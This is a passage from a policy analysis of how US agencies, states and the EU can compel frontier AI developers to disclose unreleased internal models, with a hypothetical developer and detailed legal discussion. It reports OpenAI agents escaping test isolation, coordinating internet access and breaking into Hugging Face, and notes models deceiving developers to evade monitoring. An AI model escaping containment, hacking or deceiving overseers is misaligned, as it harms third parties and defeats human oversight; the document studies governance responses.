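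Larkspur should spend more effort on the conditions. It can mark every page as a trade secret and ask for a written promise of confidentiality, which would help it under both *Argus Leader* and *Monsanto*. It can also ask the regulator to limit access to a few named readers, give notice before sending the file to another agency, and have officials read the file at Larkspur's offices without taking a copy. The regulator doesn't have to agree to all of this, and it might reasonably insist on a copy if its experts need weeks to study the method.

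Larkspur has to hand over the recipe: the proportions of each kind of data, the filtering rules, and the experiments that showed the saving. It can't withhold the one step that makes the method work because that step is the most valuable. It can withhold the weights, the training data themselves, and everything about L5 unrelated to the mix, because the regulator hasn't asked for them.

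## What can a government obtain over a developer's objection?

No American regulator has the power over training methods that the imaginary regulator in the last example had. But even without section 705 of the Defense Production Act, investigators, prosecutors and congressional committees can compel a frontier developer to hand over almost any document it has. They can do so only for purposes within their legal authority, and nobody who can compel documents is responsible for keeping track of frontier AI.

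| Tool | Who can use it | What they need first | What it reaches | How long it takes | How a company can resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demand | The FTC | Reason to believe the company has material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice | Documents, written answers, testimony | Weeks to months | Petition the FTC, then make it go to court |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee, often its chair alone | A subject on which Congress could legislate | Almost anything | Weeks, or most of a year if the company fights | Negotiate, or refuse and risk contempt |
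| Grand jury subpoena | A federal prosecutor | A criminal investigation, but no proof | Documents and testimony about the possible crime | Usually weeks | Ask a judge to cancel or narrow it |
| Search warrant | Police or federal agents, with a judge's approval | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | The items that the warrant describes | Federal agents must search within 14 days | Only afterwards, in court |
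| State attorney general's demand | The attorney general | Usually a possible breach of state consumer law | Documents, answers, testimony | Weeks to months | Challenge it in court |
| Federal contract condition | The agency that is buying | The company's signature | Whatever the contract specifies | From the start of the contract | Don't sign |

Courts are lenient towards agencies that demand information. In a 1950 case about salt producers, the Supreme Court held that the FTC could investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand has to fall within the agency's authority, be reasonably specific and seek relevant information. A developer will therefore often be able to narrow a demand, but will seldom defeat it.

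### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC enforces federal consumer protection law and some competition law. On 30 September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, amid scrutiny of security incidents they hadn't previously disclosed. The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

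On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC sought documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It planned to send demands to other AI organisations later.

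Twelve days after the first demands, the FTC ordered Anthropic executives to testify. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public the same day. The company said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

Section 20 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC send these demands. Each demand must describe the conduct under investigation and name the law that the company may have broken. A company has at most 20 days to ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand, unless the agency grants an extension, and FTC rules give the agency 40 days to decide. Without an extension, the process can therefore take up to 60 days. If the FTC rejects the request, the company can still refuse to comply, and the FTC must then ask a federal court to order compliance.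 But the FTC normally publishes companies' requests to withdraw or narrow demands, so a company that objects may draw attention to the documents it wants to protect.

### Why is consumer protection an awkward fit?

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

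The incidents fit these definitions fairly well. A developer that advertises careful safeguards while its agents break into other people's servers may have misled its customers. An inquiry into incidents can also reach unreleased models, since several of the incidents involved them. If L5, the secret model at the imaginary developer Larkspur, had hacked a website during a test, an FTC lawyer might well learn of L5 from the incident log.

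Questions about research progress fit poorly with the FTC's consumer protection authority. If Larkspur's research goes twice as fast, its customers aren't injured and probably get a better product. The FTC would need to connect its question to something Larkspur had told customers. If Larkspur's website promised that people direct all of its research, for example, the FTC could ask how much of that research AI was directing. The FTC would have no such basis for questioning a rival that had promised nothing, so a developer that says more in public is easier to investigate.

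The FTC also can't share everything it collects with the officials who would understand it best. The Act lets it share documents from such an investigation with other law enforcement agencies for law enforcement purposes, but neither CAISI, which tests models, nor the National Security Agency is a law enforcement agency.

Section 6(b) of the same Act would suit these questions better. It allows the FTC to order companies to file annual or special reports about their business and practices, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The FTC used it in January 2024 to question OpenAI, Anthropic and their big investors about their partnerships. Because there are few frontier developers, an order could also avoid the White House paperwork review that applies when ten or more companies are questioned. The FTC could probably require each developer to report its computing power every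 year, because control of scarce chips is an ordinary competition question, but it would have more trouble justifying a demand for test results on biological weapons.

A company can also object to the motive for a demand. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, because it was probably retaliation for the group's speech. In its share filing, Anthropic predicted that it would continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. But Anthropic's models did send false information to public agencies, which would make retaliation hard to prove.

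### Congress and the prosecutors

A congressional committee could ask about the pace of research directly, because Congress could pass a law on it. Committees don't consider themselves bound by trade secrecy or attorney-client privilege. Companies generally can't sue to stop a committee's subpoena in advance, because the Constitution protects legislators' official work from lawsuits.

Enforcing a subpoena is slower. If a company refuses to comply, the full House or Senate can refer the case for criminal contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also sue to enforce the subpoena. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website. The following March, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce the subpoena, and in August a judge ordered him to comply. A developer releasing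 leading models at OpenAI's early 2026 pace would have released about seven in those ten months.

Prosecutors can move faster. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that a judge should reject a grand jury subpoena as irrelevant only if there is no reasonable possibility that the material will bear on the investigation. A corporation can't refuse on the ground that its documents would incriminate it. If prosecutors fear that the company will delete files, they can get a warrant and send agents without notice. The company doesn't have to be a suspect. In 1978 the Court upheld a search of a student newspaper for photographs of a violent demonstration, although the police didn't suspect its staff of a crime.

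But prosecutors need a possible crime to investigate, and it isn't illegal to keep a model secret or do research quickly. If foreign spies stole L5's weights, the FBI would have good reason to find out what L5 was and who could copy it. Prosecutors can tell national security officials what a grand jury learns about foreign intelligence, but secrecy rules generally stop them from giving the rest to a regulator.

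### States and contracts

State attorneys general can use their states' consumer protection laws, and they often work together. A group of them sued OpenAI on the day the FTC made its first demands, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Through the lawsuit, the states can demand any documents relevant to their claims, within the limits of what a judge considers proportionate.

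California and Delaware have extra authority over OpenAI because their attorneys general supervise charities and a nonprofit foundation controls the company. The attorneys general examined OpenAI's reorganisation at length before allowing it in October 2025, with conditions on safety governance. They do not have this authority over developers that no charity controls.

A federal agency that buys AI can ask for information that no statute requires, such as notice of every new internal model. A company that hid a breach of an important condition while billing the government could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. But an agency has this leverage only over companies that want the contract. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms for how the military could use its models, and the dispute went to court.

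### Couldn't the intelligence agencies find out for themselves?

American intelligence agencies are good at learning secrets, but the law mostly directs them to collect intelligence abroad. The National Security Act gives the CIA "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions".

Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence since 1981, treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may collect public information about such a company, anything it agrees to give them, and foreign intelligence that concerns it. But section 2.3 forbids agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of Americans or American companies, such as a company's training run in Texas.

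The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 adds limits that a president can't remove by order. To tap Larkspur's communications for intelligence purposes, the government would normally have to show a special court probable cause that Larkspur was a foreign power or an agent of one. Section 702 of the Act, which permits a large programme of surveillance without individual warrants, has never allowed the government to target an American company or anyone inside the country. The FBI can use national security letters to demand some records from communications companies without a judge, but these letters cover customer and billing details, not research.

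Agencies can still learn about American developers indirectly. If the NSA intercepts foreign spies discussing weights they have stolen from Larkspur, it may learn about L5, subject to rules on handling information about Americans. Otherwise the agency mostly depends on the developer's consent, as it does under the voluntary testing framework of June 2026.

### What did Anthropic have to tell investors?

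Anthropic disclosed one of the most important facts about its research in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document meant for people buying shares. A company that offers shares to the public must describe the main risks of the investment, and buyers can sue if it leaves out an important fact that the rules require. The government doesn't vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's statement states that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not passed judgement on its accuracy or adequacy.

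Anthropic's SEC filing spent 90 pages on risks, including that the company's products could pose an "existential risk to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Its most revealing passage concerned the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of it.

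| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November 2026 | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The last version also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, the system card for its new model, Mythos 5.2, had said that the company didn't think the model met the threshold but was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who read only the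 system card would have missed the news.

No law required Anthropic to have this threshold, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls itself a "voluntary framework". But once the company had decided that it met the threshold, omitting this from the share offering would have been a legal risk. Securities law thus led Anthropic to disclose its conclusion but little of the evidence for it. In the filing, the company didn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them and when.

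It isn't known whether the SEC asked for the changes. The agency normally waits at least 20 business days after clearing an offering before it publishes its letters to the company, so outsiders may find out as early as mid-December.

Investors also got financial information about computing power. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the November amendment put Anthropic's compute commitments at $895.4 billion, and that the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. At Epoch AI's estimated price for Grok 4, $5 billion would buy about fifty training runs of 10^26 operations. An official could use these figures to judge the overall scale of Anthropic's computing, but not the size of any particular run. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the company's business plan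 was to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if that plan failed.

A private developer that isn't offering shares to the public doesn't have to file anything like this. Google is listed, but a company that large can more easily treat a change in one research group as too small to matter to investors. Listed companies can also sometimes stay silent, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that the main rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The law on share offerings does cover some omissions, which is one reason a company may reveal more when it first sells shares than later.

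### May a company stay silent, or even lie?

Suppose an official phones Larkspur's head of policy and asks whether the company has a model stronger than L4, the one it sells. He can decline to answer. If he says no, knowing about L5 and knowing that it's illegal to lie, he commits a crime under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, punishable by up to five years in prison. He doesn't have to be under oath, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1998 that a one-word lie is enough. The lie must be material, meaning it could influence an official decision, and a lie about L5 probably could.

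He might instead say, "L4 is the best model we sell." That is true but misleads the official. In 1973 the Court held that a literally true but evasive answer isn't perjury. In 2025 it held that another federal ban on false statements, which concerns loans, doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true. Courts would probably treat this part of section 1001 the same way.

Section 1001 also prohibits hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". This prohibition usually applies only if the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out convictions for concealment because the defendant had no such duty. Larkspur has no federal duty to disclose L5.

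The official would do better to ask whether anyone at Larkspur has trained a model that beats L4 on a named test. The head of policy would then have to tell the truth, lie or refuse, and a refusal would be informative. Asking takes almost no effort and requires no subpoena, but the official has to think of the question. Section 1001 wouldn't ordinarily cover a false blog post, or a lie to an outside evaluator such as METR, because neither is a statement in a federal matter.

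### What can insiders tell officials?

An employee can solve the official's problem by telling her that L5 exists. Whether the law protects that employee depends mostly on what the company has done wrong, where the employee works and who receives the information.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud and certain other frauds. But keeping a model secret isn't in itself a fraud, so the Act wouldn't normally protect an employee who told officials about the model. The SEC also bars companies, including private ones, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it.

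Section 4712 of the public contracts code, a lesser-known federal law, could matter more. It protects employees of federal contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. The law doesn't explicitly require the danger to come from the contract, though a court might interpret it as doing so. An engineer at a developer that sells to the government could therefore have some protection even if the company has broken no law.

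Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has protected some of a developer's employees when they report concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

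The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer who notices something alarming while fixing the data centre's network may not. An older California law protects nearly all employees, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. British employment law is broader in this respect, since it can protect any worker who tells the proper authority that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger.

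OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows another gap. The company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Chan,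 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't specified what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule while doing something useful. But California's new protections cover disclosures to officials and certain people inside the company, not to an outside evaluator like METR. An employee who tells an evaluator too much therefore takes a risk that they might avoid by going to the attorney general. Evaluators have told the public, and so the government, a good deal that officials hadn't demanded. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the researchers fear a chilling effect on their former colleagues. If they are right, employees will be more guarded with the next evaluator.

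### Could these demands replace routine reporting?

Most of these tools work only after someone notices that something has gone wrong. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and the FTC sent its demands at least 75 days later. The agency would have had even less reason to write to a company whose internal models, however powerful, had caused no known trouble.

Demands also produce information that is hard to compare. Larkspur might measure its research pace by test scores, while a competitor uses staff surveys. Their subpoenaed files could run to millions of pages without revealing which company's research was moving faster. With a routine form, a government can require every developer to report the same measure on the same date, and can send the answers to an agency whose staff understand them. When information comes from separate demands, a prosecutor, the FTC and a congressional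 committee may each hold a different part of it and be unable or unwilling to share it.

But a government can demand much more than a completed form. Suppose Larkspur reports that a human expert reviews 95 per cent of the changes L5 makes to its training code. The figure may be accurate, but only the engineers' logs and messages would show that the average review took four seconds. Investigators can question those engineers under oath. They can also demand the bills from Larkspur's cloud provider, which would show how much computing the company bought even if its own records were incomplete.

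Even a very short routine report would make such demands more useful, because investigators would know which models to ask about.

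## What do state and European laws make developers report?

California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start in 2027. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents and to send regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. Neither state requires developers to report how large a training run is or how many unreleased models they have. The European Union requires notice of large training runs, but only for models covered by its law, mostly those intended for the European market.

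| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Training operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 for the strictest duties |
| What officials get routinely | Summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus a registration statement | Notice that a model has passed or will pass the threshold |
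| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the states require

California's *SB 53* (2025) was the model for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. New York rewrote its act in 2026 through *A. 9449*, which repeats whole passages of the Californian text. Both laws put most of their duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

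A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, which makes the promises in it legally binding. A company can limit what it is legally bound to do by making its more ambitious promises elsewhere. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

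When a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report on it. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* lists the contents, which for a large developer include summaries of its risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. But both states define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so Larkspur, the imaginary developer, never has to publish a report on L5, which it uses only in-house.

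Developers can redact these published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The redaction clause doesn't cover the confidential summaries that go to the state, but developers write those summaries themselves and can leave out sensitive details without marking the omission.

New York has a stricter deadline than California for reporting incidents. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, a developer has 72 hours from when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. California allows 15 days from discovery, which leaves more room to argue about when the period began.

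But both states use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so New York will mostly get reports of the same few events sooner. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm as the bill went through. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures.

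New York will also have a register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state began taking registrations on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

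The register won't list developers' models, but New York might be able to fix this without a new law. The act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and developers must renew it whenever the information materially changes. The office could therefore try adding a question about unreleased models to the form. Larkspur would object that the act already lists what a statement must identify, and that the register was only meant to list companies. Larkspur might win, but adding the question would take the state very little effort.

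The Illinois law, SB 315, requires third-party evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Drafts of the California and New York laws contained similar requirements, but legislators removed them. An evaluator can examine the evidence behind a company's account of itself, which officials in California and New York have no routine way to do. How much Illinois officials gain will depend on what the evaluator tells them.

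The state fines are small for these companies. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue brings in enough to cover New York's $3 million fine in about half an hour, whereas the European maximum of 3 per cent of revenue would cost it $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. A state could fine a company for several violations at once, and no developer wants a court to find that it misled the public about catastrophic risk, but a company determined to hide something could still afford the state fines.

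### What does California learn about internal use?

California's most unusual requirement is that developers regularly summarize "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. The default schedule is every three months, but a developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, a developer needs the state's agreement to change the schedule.

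Because of the word "any", a company that assesses nothing has nothing to summarise. But it must publish a framework describing how it assesses the risks of internal use, and follow it. Larkspur would therefore break the law if it used L5 for a year without assessing those risks, unless its framework was vague enough to allow this.

Kwon and Casper also point out that neither state defines "extensive" internal use. This leaves a gap, but a smaller one than they suggest, because the word appears only in the part of each law about reviewing assessments before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The duty to send summaries covers any amount of internal use.

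A more serious weakness is how little a summary has to contain. SB 53 doesn't require it to name the models, count them, give their training compute or describe their work. Suppose Larkspur's summary reads:

> We assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use of our frontier models this quarter and found that the risk was low and our safeguards were adequate.

This might well comply, and the official reading it wouldn't learn that L5 existed. If Larkspur had trained L5 with 9 × 10^25 operations, it could leave the model out entirely, because L5 wouldn't be a frontier model under the law.

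Officials may also not hear about a model until weeks after a developer's staff start using it. Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If the company's next summary was due at the end of March, California could have heard about the model 35 days after staff started, shortly before selected partners got it. If the company had instead filed a summary a week before staff started, the next one wouldn't have been due until mid-May.

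A model can also change between summaries. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools throughout February. Each change may be minor by the company's own criteria, but by March the system can do far more than it could when assessed. Larkspur could let L5 start training runs in February and still send an accurate summary of the January assessment.

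Officials can compare a summary with the previous one, ask the company what has changed, and refer a suspicious summary to the attorney general. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including statements that aren't public. A true but misleading answer is probably legal under federal law, but in California a developer that gave one about catastrophic risk would need to show that it acted in good faith and that the answer was reasonable in the circumstances.

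However, SB 53 doesn't entitle the Office of Emergency Services to see the assessment behind the summary. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state for checking whether a company's account of what happens inside the company is accurate. The attorney general could investigate, but would first need a reason for suspicion, which a bland summary doesn't provide.

### What has the first year of SB 53 shown?

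The law's first big test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) explains that most of the agents were copies of a research model OpenAI had never released. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with the usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to get internet access and then coordinated the attack.

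This attack was close to what the lawmakers behind SB 53 had worried about, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The clause on deceptive models comes closest to covering the attack, but getting out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, told Pho that it was a mistake to choose it over his earlier, broader bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

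A month later, OpenAI called on California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

Outsiders can't yet judge how well the confidential reports work. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first annual report on incidents isn't due until 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals. Most of the public evidence from the first year therefore concerns an event that the law didn't cover.

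*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, still considers SB 53 a critical first step. The study presents the law as a way to avoid locking in bad rules by legislating too early or leaving people exposed to serious risks by waiting. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws. The study concludes that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Its authors also want the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

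*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compares all three state laws and reaches a similar conclusion. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

I find this argument convincing for safety methods, but less so for basic facts.

A rule about how to test a model may be outdated within a year, but the number of unreleased models a company has will be worth knowing as long as companies build models.

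Critics disagree about SB 53's main problem. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* instead raises the concern that companies will file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, making the useful ones hard to find.

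The worry about verification is more serious than the worry about dull summaries, which take little time to read. The attorney general can act against a company that falsely reports no change, but only if somebody finds out that the report was false. California has started to develop ways to check such reports. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two recently signed laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and the other a state register of AI auditors. It also recommends making independent oversight mandatory, which suggests that these laws don't already do so.

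### Can state reports reach Washington?

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with federal officials. That permission doesn't mention the summaries of internal use, which the law requires the office to restrict to staff with a specific need to know. It is therefore unclear whether a Californian official could legally send one to CAISI.

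New York's law is clearer. From January, the state's office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. Federal agencies could therefore get information from New York that California may be unable to give them, but only about models covered by New York's RAISE Act, which applies to those that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If Larkspur keeps L5 in California and lets nobody in its Manhattan office use it, New York may never receive a summary that covers L5.

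Narayan's article suggests sharing the reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already have. This is practical because New York put its Department of Financial Services in charge of the RAISE Act. States wouldn't have to build a new system or pass new laws, but they also wouldn't be required to send anything.

The states and the federal government also have political reasons not to cooperate. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. According to CSIS, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws in 2025 but dropped it.

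SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their reporting duties, the federal government would lose the only routine source of information about internal models that it might have been able to use.

### What does Europe require?

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, roughly what American laws call foundation models. Every company that puts one on the European market must keep technical documentation, including how much computation was used in training and where the training data came from. The company must give this documentation to the authorities on request. It must also publish a summary of the training data.

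The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. Developers book their computing power in advance, so they can have to give notice before training ends. This requirement is the closest equivalent still in force to the training-run reports that Biden ordered in 2023, and its threshold is ten times lower. It probably covers most of the leading models of 2025 that the American scheme would have missed.

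If OpenAI intended to sell GPT-6.1 Astra in Europe, it may have had to notify the European Commission well before it cancelled the model's release, unless the model counted as a new version of one it had already reported. No American rule required a similar notice.

Developers of systemic-risk models also have to test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it is following the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it is following the Act.

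Under the Code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each systemic-risk model when it puts the model on the market. The Code also defines serious incidents much more broadly than the American states do. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if nobody gets hurt. This includes the quiet theft that California's definition leaves out. Kwon and Casper note that this duty applies throughout a model's life, so it doesn't depend on a release.

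The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand a model's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, and can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. If the documents aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to the source code. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

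CAISI has none of these powers over a developer that refuses to cooperate. But the AI Office can use them only on models that the Act covers.

### Does European law cover a model used only in San Francisco?

Kwon and Casper argue that the Act covers most internal models. Its duties for models begin when a company places one on the market, which seems to exclude L5. But recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use". A company that connects a model to its tools and gives it real work has usually built a system, so the model would count as placed on the market.

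The argument has some force for a model that staff use in Europe, but much less for one they use only in California, because the Act defines putting into service as supply for use "in the Union". L5's users are in San Francisco. The same recital says that the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes unless these are essential for providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights. Recitals guide judges but don't bind them, and these boundaries are untested.

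Another clause extends the Act to foreign companies if people in the EU use their system's output. That clause covers AI systems, not the models inside them, so it wouldn't bring L5 under the duties to notify and test.

| How Larkspur uses L5 | Do the EU's duties for models apply to L5? |
|---|---|
| Research by staff in San Francisco | Almost certainly not |
| Research by staff in Paris as well | Arguable, but the exception for internal processes may exclude it |
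| Checking answers for a service that Larkspur sells in Europe | Probably, because the service depends on it |
| Writing training data for L6, a model that Larkspur sells in Europe | Arguable for L5; they clearly apply to L6 |

Even if L5 were covered, officials would learn less about it than about a model on sale. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code ties the detailed model reports to placing a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office would mainly see the safety framework, which describes the company's general procedures. The Office could ask for more only if it already knew about L5.

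Some companies may report more than they must. OpenAI told European authorities about the Hugging Face attack, although most of the agents were copies of an unreleased model. It isn't clear whether OpenAI thought the Act required the report or was simply being careful, but it has good reason to be careful because the AI Office can fine it over its other models.

If the AI Office discovers L5, it will most likely be through L6. L6's documentation has to describe where its training data came from, so a truthful file would show that another Larkspur model wrote some of that data. The Office could then ask what that model was. By that time, Larkspur might have been using L5 for a year.

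## What reporting duties have been proposed, and what would they miss?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the year's proposals to make frontier developers report to the federal government. Senator Mark Warner's bills would require reporting only when a company plans to release a model, so they would miss models meant only for in-house use. The main House bill would cover those models too, though only above a compute threshold that officials could raise but not lower. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

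### The main bill before Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It borrows much from California's law, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. Large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. Like California's law, the bill doesn't require the summary to name or count the models.

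The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is much wider than California's. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The definition would cover the quiet theft that California leaves out. It would probably also cover the break-in at Hugging Face, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control" and a company could dispute whether the break-in counts. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred.

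The bill would also require "very large" developers to hire an evaluator, licensed by the Commerce Department, to check what they report. A developer is "very large" if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The evaluator could read unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems, including those for internal use. It would report at least every six months, and Commerce would receive each report at the same time as the company, so the company could not soften it first. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the evaluator would have seven days to tell Commerce.

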